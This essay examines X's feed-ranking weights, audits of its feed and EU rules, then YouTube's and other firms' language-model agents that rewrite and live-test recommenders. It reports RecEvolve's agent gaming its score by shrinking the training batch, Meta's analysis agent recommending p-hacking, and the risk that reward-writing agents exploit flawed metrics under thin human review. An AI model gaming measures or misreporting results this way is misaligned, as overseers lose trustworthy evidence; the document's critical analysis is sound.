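Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October Musk described two further models, one that predicts more accurately how long people will view a post and one that searches for posts they are likely to read to the end. He also claimed that time spent on X was growing exponentially. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that nobody had verified his chart of this growth, and that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have or whether every user had them. Ranking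 posts by viewing time could favour careful explanations over quick jokes, but it could also favour furious arguments, because people read those to the end too.

The code releases became much more frequent in the autumn, which made it possible to follow individual score weights. Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December, compares the versions with help from Anthropic's Claude. His reading is unofficial, but it shows how much of the ranking X still adjusts by number. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" response changed as follows:

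| Date | Points |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Early December | −55.72 |

The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent each, and the last is almost exactly 5 per cent. Such round steps suggest that people set the weight, or that a program tested fixed increments, rather than that a model fitted the weight to data.

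In December a predicted like was worth 0.708 points, so a 1 per cent chance of "not interested" cancelled out a 79 per cent chance of a like. With weights this unequal, small errors in predicting a rare response can reorder the feed. Mick says the penalty became harsher, and it did rise in points. But the weight on likes rose faster, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes in August to 79 in December.

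X also began using a Grok-based check to label posts that fish for replies. The ranking code looks up these labels for the 200 leading candidates in each feed. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post do not count towards its score. This is another written rule, added because a formula that rewards replies also rewards people who beg for them. Mick thought the rule was probably active but could not confirm it, because the final switch was not in the public code. As with the factor of 0.75 in the older system, one unpublished setting can leave an auditor unsure whether a visible rule has any effect.

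Other rules were ready but switched off. One would cut the score of a post from a stranger by 70 per cent if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks. X calls this pattern "negativity", although a public safety warning might also match it. The code also contained a score for finishing a video, with a weight of zero.

### Audits that watch the feed

Researchers can study what X shows people without knowing which code it runs. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues used 1,120 accounts run by AI agents. They created 14 personas from US census data and survey research on political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Between 5 and 28 November 2024, the agents browsed both the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. They could like a post, follow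 its author, read the replies or ignore it. In total, they saw posts more than 200,000 times.

The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning material than the Following feed. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning users fewer of them than the Following feed did.

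The researchers gave some agents the same persona and instructions but changed the age, gender or location shown on their accounts, to test how the platform responded to those details. Averaged over all personas, the details made almost no difference. Individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and these went in different directions.

A study of real users, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, suggests one reason for the hostile material. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein and his co-researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. The participants answered a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded both feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their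 values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them.

Epstein's team traced this to replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. People liked and reposted posts they agreed with but often replied to ones they didn't, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from the replies. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. The study was observational, so it cannot establish that replying caused the later posts to appear in people's feeds. Bier answered that the algorithm had once favoured replies in this way but no longer did.

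The agents in Morosini and colleagues' audit never replied to anyone, yet their feeds still contained extra toxic posts, so a user's own angry replies cannot be the whole explanation. The system may also have learned from other people's replies which posts provoke a response, or it may have treated opening a reply thread as a sign of interest.

Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, discusses two other studies. In one, a 2025 experiment, researchers re-ranked people's X feeds to reduce antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts. Participants' feelings towards their political opponents changed by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change. This is evidence that the order of a feed can affect people, regardless of why X chose its own order.

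Graham and Mark Andrejevic also found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent and retweets by 238 per cent after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. They consider this a sign of algorithmic bias. But the endorsement was major news and came on the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, so greater public interest could explain at least part of the increase.

Most of this evidence is older than the system X published. Morosini and colleagues' data, like Epstein's, come from late 2024, a year before the date Musk gives for the switch to AI. Researchers cannot tell from these results whether the new model has the same tendencies, or whether the July boost reduced them. A platform that changes its weights every few weeks can always respond to an audit by saying that the feed has since changed. Agents could shorten the delay between a change and its audit, since researchers could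 keep the same personas running and compare their feeds before and after each release.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators powers that outside auditors lack. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. According to Bekavac and Mayer, Article 27 requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, and Article 38 requires at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. X would therefore need to revise its explanation when those parameters change. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests, though, that switching to a feed without profiling may not undo the algorithm's earlier influence.

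Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health, minors or fundamental rights, and list recommender design as a factor. Platforms must carry out the assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Replacing most of a ranking system with a new model may well require one.

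Under Article 40, regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and approved researchers can request private data to study systemic risks. The Act does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that nothing in Article 40 excludes it. Publishing code voluntarily, as X has done, does not exempt a platform from these duties.

In January 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, asked X for internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about any changes made during the rest of that year. It also requested access to some of X's technical interfaces to study how posts spread. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok on X and extended an investigation begun in 2023 to cover the switch to a recommender based on Grok.

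The law is less clear about a change like the one in July. X presented it as a small tweak, and a company is unlikely to prepare a formal risk assessment every time it adjusts a weight. But Bier later credited the tweak with cutting ragebait to a tenth of its former level. The duty to assess a change in advance depends on the platform recognising that the change will matter, and X seems to have learned how large the effect was only after making the change.

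## YouTube's self-evolving system: language-model agents that rewrite the recommender

X's engineers decided how much to boost friends' posts, but at YouTube, language-model agents now propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the live tests. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools, such as a training system or a database. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini models that have changed how YouTube ranks videos on its watch page. The agents can alter how the ranking model learns, how its network is built and which reward it learns to maximise.

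### A search on two levels

The ranking model learns from logged behaviour. For a given configuration Φ, training looks for the parameters θ that have the lowest loss on the logs D:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

The configuration covers what engineers would normally decide before training starts, including the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into new parameters), the network's structure and the definition of the reward. L is a proxy loss because it measures how well the model predicts a reward that somebody constructed.

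The agents search for the configuration whose trained model does best with real users:

Φ* = the Φ that maximises the expected value of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for YouTube's north star metrics, the slow, top-level measures the company uses to judge a change. G covers costs such as training, and C is the limit on those costs.

Training can reduce L by following its slope, but this method doesn't work for M because M has no slope. Measuring M for a new configuration requires training the model, showing its recommendations to users and waiting days or weeks. Engineers used to search for better configurations by hand. Giving this search to agents speeds up the outer loop. In some of Krueger and colleagues' simulations, this kind of process favoured changing the users.

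People still choose M, but Wang and colleagues give only watch time as an example of what it contains. They report results for two unnamed metrics, one covering all of YouTube and the other a single "surface", or part of the site. They say they aim for long-term satisfaction but acknowledge that nobody can observe it directly, so M is also a proxy. If M were total watch time, a change that kept people watching for an extra half hour they later regretted would count as a success.

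### One proposal, from prompt to live test

An offline agent generates ideas for changing the recommender and discards most of them before they reach users. Its work is split into three specialised roles, one each for the optimiser, the architecture and the reward, because irrelevant material interfered with the work of a single role that had access to the whole codebase.

One of the most successful proposals came from the agent in the architecture role. Its prompt ranks the metrics to raise by importance and sets limits, such as that another metric may worsen by at most 1 per cent. It also contains the current configuration and the experiment journal, a record of earlier changes and their results. The agent proposed adding a gate to the part of the network that represents the user's request as a vector. A gate multiplies each number in the vector by a factor that depends on the context,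 so the network can filter out parts that are only noise for that request.

The agent wrote a short explanation and a diff, which is a list of the lines to change. Wang and colleagues asked for a diff because agents that rewrote the whole configuration tended to leave out settings that should have stayed. A language model in a second role then corrected the syntax, and the system trained the new version and measured its loss. The agent explored hundreds of designs this way, and only those with a statistically significant improvement in loss went forward.

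An online agent then manages a queue of proposals from both agents and engineers, normally handling them in order of arrival. For each one, it checks that the code compiles, that there is enough data to learn from and that the model has not drifted too far from the existing one. It waits for training to finish, then sends a share of YouTube's traffic to the new model for a set period. If a metric crosses a safety threshold, the agent can stop the test early. After the test, it records the live results in the journal.

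The offline agent reads those results before its next round of proposals. After the gate succeeded, the agent proposed a refined version with a different mathematical function and an extra step to keep the numbers on a similar scale.

Wang and colleagues compared several agent set-ups on improving the optimiser, with six runs of 70 ideas each. Agents that had the journal's full history, sorted by loss, found better settings than agents with no history or only the five best results. A larger Gemini model also did better than a smaller one.

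### The steps left to people

According to Wang and colleagues, engineers only need to supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. They can also steer the agents towards a topic, add constraints or move a proposal up the queue.

The workload comparison shows zero hours of engineering time for each agent-run experiment, which must leave out the time spent on ideas and reviews. Wang and colleagues do not describe what reviewers look at or how often they reject a change that raised the metrics. A person who reviewed 100 experiments in a 40-hour week would have 24 minutes for each.

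A review can reject most proposals and still provide little protection. *AgentX* (2026), a paper by engineers at Kuaishou, describes a similar system in which 106 of 374 ideas passed human review and production checks. Nearly two-thirds of the rejections were made because another experiment was already using the same setting. Only about 1 per cent of the rejections were for a weak hypothesis, a likely null result or a risk to a guardrail metric (a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a limit).

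### The agent that edits the reward

The reward agent needs a different way to compare candidates because changing the reward gives the ranking model a different task, while a new optimiser or network only affects how well the model does a fixed one.

Suppose the agent proposed a reward of 1 for every video. A model could predict it with zero loss and learn nothing about viewers. Changing the units would also distort the comparison, since measuring watch time in hours instead of minutes divides every squared error by 3,600. Wang and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a reward based only on clicks produces a lower loss than one that combines clicks with satisfaction because it is easier to predict, even though it isn't a better target.

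The reward agent therefore uses database queries to search the logs for signals that correlate with behaviour YouTube considers desirable, such as long watches. Candidates that pass this filter must still succeed in a live test.

But this filter is biased toward signals that resemble watch time. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of logs, a signal marking late-night autoplay sessions has a correlation of 0.6 with long watches, and a survey answer that the time was well spent has a correlation of 0.1. The filter would score the autoplay signal above the survey answer, and watch time itself above both, even though the survey answer contains more information that watch time lacks.

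A correlation in old logs may also disappear once the recommender starts to optimize for the signal, because people change their behavior in response, as publishers did after Facebook set new ranking weights in 2018.

The reward that YouTube adopted has three new parts: whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, the user's affinity for the channel, and the quality of the video. Wang and colleagues do not define these signals or give their weights, so "quality" could refer to the picture, viewers' ratings or something else.

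The paper describes the agent's work as "redefining the business logic of success". The agent redefines success for the ranking model, but it cannot edit the north star metrics. The live test should reject a bad reward written by the agent if those metrics are sound, but if they are flawed, the agent will be good at finding rewards that exploit the flaw, and the live test will approve them.

The new reward does have an advantage for control, because an engineer can read its formula, including the three added terms. A preference that the model has learned from data is harder to inspect because it is spread over the model's parameters.

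### Small gains and a large number of tests

Wang and colleagues report these live results for six of the agents' changes:

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for one surface |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
| Training made four times faster | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Training made twice as fast again | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| Gate in the network | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| Refined gate | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
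| New reward | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

A star marks a result that is significant at the 95 per cent level, so its confidence interval excludes zero. For the new reward, the true effect on the YouTube-wide metric could be between just above zero and just under 0.06 per cent.

Gains this small can still matter to a company. If people watched a billion hours a day and the metric were watch time, 0.06 per cent would be 600,000 hours a day. The two changes to training speed only had to avoid doing harm, and neither shows a significant loss.

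The refined gate is harder to judge because it improved the metric for its own surface but not the one for the whole site. It may have drawn activity from other parts of YouTube. Anyone who looked only at the surface metric would count it as a clear success.

According to Wang and colleagues, the agents' optimiser, gate and reward outperformed the versions engineers had designed. They say the agents run around 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for engineers.

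Neither comparison measures how often the agents' ideas succeed. At Kuaishou, where the engineers counted failures too, 2.7 per cent of the agents' ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1 per cent of the engineers' ideas. The agents still came out ahead because they tested more ideas. Each of the system's "workers" ran about 12 experiments at once, while an engineer ran 1.5.

### How many of the gains are real

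Testing more ideas also produces more false gains. If a platform runs live tests of 100 changes that have no effect, about five will look significant by chance at the 95 per cent confidence level, and about half of those will look like gains.

A useless change is more likely to pass by luck if a significant gain on either of two metrics counts as success. If the two metrics varied independently, nearly five of the 100 useless changes would pass. Requiring a gain on both would let far fewer through. The new optimiser, the gate and the new reward all improved both of YouTube's metrics, so they are harder to dismiss as luck than the refined gate.

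The share of false gains among the winners depends on how many of the ideas work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use this formula:

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π))

Here π is the share of ideas with no effect, α is the chance that such an idea shows a significant gain, and 1 − β is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. They set α to 0.025, because only the gains among the false alarms lead to a launch. With an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, 1,000 tests would turn out as follows:

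| Ideas that work | Real gains detected | False gains | False share of all gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 120 | 21 | 15% |
| 10% | 80 | 22 or 23 | 22% |
| 2% | 16 | 24 or 25 | 60% |

In slides for a talk, Kohavi (2022) lists a success rate of 15 per cent for Bing and 10 per cent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. The bottom row shows what could happen if agents filled the queue with weaker ideas. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyses 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimates that between 18 and 25 per cent of results significant at this level were null effects.

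Nobody outside Google can make this calculation for YouTube, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many live tests were run to find the changes that launched. If all the changes tested were useless, chance alone would be expected to produce an average of 0.5 false gains in 20 tests and 12 or 13 in 500, which is about twice the number of changes in the table. The offline filter should keep many useless changes out of live testing, but its effect on the success rate is unknown.

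Kuaishou's engineers do report how many live experiments they ran. Of the 100, they judged ten fit to launch. If almost all of the 100 had no real effect, and the usual 95 per cent threshold applied, two or three would be expected to look like improvements by chance. Ten is well above that, which is good evidence that the system finds some real improvements.

When a platform keeps only the changes that do well in tests, the measured gains are also likely to be too high. Suppose a change truly adds 0.03 per cent, but the test's margin of error is 0.06 points either way. The result can be statistically significant only if chance raises the measured gain to at least 0.06 per cent, twice its true value.

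Kohavi and colleagues warn that trying an idea several times increases the risk further, and an agent with a journal of near misses can easily do that. People can misuse an agent in the same way. Meta built one to help employees analyse A/B tests, and Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result. In some sessions the agent itself recommended p-hacking, which means searching the data for an analysis that gives the desired answer, for example by removing unfavourable days. Someone who checked ten independent weeks of a change that had no effect would have about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one false gain.

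Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests. Daley and colleagues recommend fixing the metrics, success criteria and duration before a test begins, and basing the launch decision on them. YouTube's online agent runs each test for a set period, which leaves less room to pick convenient dates. Wang and colleagues do not say whether its launch criteria are also fixed in advance.

Testing every winner a second time is a simple remedy. In the table's middle row, this would reduce the false gains from about 22 to fewer than one and keep 64 of the 80 real gains. The platform would lose the other 16 and need more live traffic for the repeat tests, but one that can run 100 experiments a week could probably accept both.

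A false gain does little direct harm if the change actually has no effect. But the change adds code that later changes will build on, and its entry in the journal leads the agent to try similar ones.

### Short edits with long effects

The agents keep better records than people often do. At Instagram, an engineer who received an alert about a model first had to find its owner. YouTube's journal records each code change with its offline and live results, so an engineer who saw a metric fall could look up recent changes and restore an earlier configuration.

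A short diff is easy to read, but one changed line in the reward could reorder recommendations for millions of people. Without instructions to explore, the agent would propose only small changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, so Wang and colleagues changed the prompt to require a share of bolder ideas.

An agent's explanation for a code change is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when the results improve. Kuaishou's system requires an agent to predict what the training logs will show if its explanation is right. In one experiment, adding a gate coincided with a small rise in prediction quality (0.0003 in AUC, on a scale where 1 is perfect). The logs showed that the gate's output had stayed close to zero throughout training, so it could not have caused the rise, and the system did not credit it. A one-line correction made the gate work, and the gain grew to 0.0022.

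Kuaishou's system lets a lesson of this kind influence future proposals only after at least two runs have provided evidence for it and a separate agent has tried to disprove the claimed cause. Wang and colleagues describe no similar checks for YouTube's journal, which records whether a change worked but does not test why.

YouTube's safety limits apply to one change at a time. Thirty changes that each worsened a metric by 0.5 per cent would all stay within a 1 per cent limit, but together they would worsen it by about 16 per cent. To detect this, a platform could keep a small group of users on an old version for several months and compare them with everyone else. The comparison would have to use measures the agents were not trying to raise, such as surveys about regret.

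Companies can also choose to exceed their own limits. At Kuaishou, a change that moderately harms a guardrail metric goes to human review, and it can still go ahead if its benefit is large enough. This avoids rejecting good changes because of noise, but reviewers then have to make the same kind of trade-off that Facebook's managers made over comments and reshares.

### EvoRec and RecEvolve

Two other systems from 2026 differ in how much they leave to people. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims for "human-free operation" at Alibaba's international shopping business. One agent reads research papers and proposes a change, and another writes the code and starts the training. After every five rounds, a third agent turns the results into written rules for later rounds, such as when to train on harder examples. A fourth coordinates the other three. Each rule points to the experiments that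 support it, so an engineer can check where it came from.

The loop ran for up to 50 rounds and improved offline measures by as much as 5.54 per cent over the strongest alternative. A seven-day live test followed on an advertising platform in South-East Asia, with 20 per cent of users in each group. Advertising revenue rose by 1.85 per cent and the click rate by 1.02 per cent, both significant at the 95 per cent level.

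Although Mu and colleagues claim more independence for their agents than the YouTube team does, their agents have less contact with users. The automated loop learns from stored data, and the live test comes after it has finished. The live evidence is also easier to interpret, because the paper reports one test of one finished model instead of a selection from an unknown number. But both live metrics are commercial, so they do not show whether shoppers were happier with what they saw.

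*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which people act as "strategic observers". The system works on a retrieval model with separate networks for users and items, like the one behind Instagram's Explore page. In about two days, the system completed 41 training runs and raised the main offline measure of ranking quality by about 20 per cent. The biggest gain came from giving more weight to training examples with longer watch times. A later version used the square root of watch time, so a 16-minute watch counted four times as much as a one-minute watch instead of 16 times.

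In a live test, user satisfaction rose by 3.77 per cent and new items found an audience faster. Pan and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, how long the test lasted or how they measured satisfaction. The gain is more than 60 times as large as the best YouTube-wide result in Wang and colleagues' table, although the metrics may not be comparable. Kohavi and colleagues advise distrusting unusually good results until there is very strong evidence for them.

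RecEvolve provides the clearest example of an agent gaming its measure. The retrieval model learns to pick out the item a user chose from the other items in the same batch of training examples. In a separate session, the system cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. That left far fewer wrong answers to choose from, so the scores rose although the model had not improved. People recognised the problem because they understood how the score depended on the batch, and they reversed the change. A more obscure shortcut might have gone unnoticed until a live test, or even after it if the live metric had the same weakness.

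This also matters for YouTube's optimiser agent, which may change the batch size too. Wang and colleagues consider its candidates comparable because the loss formula stays the same, but in RecEvolve the task became easier without anyone rewriting the scoring formula. YouTube's agent could take the same shortcut unless the validation loss is calculated on a fixed set of examples that the agent cannot alter.
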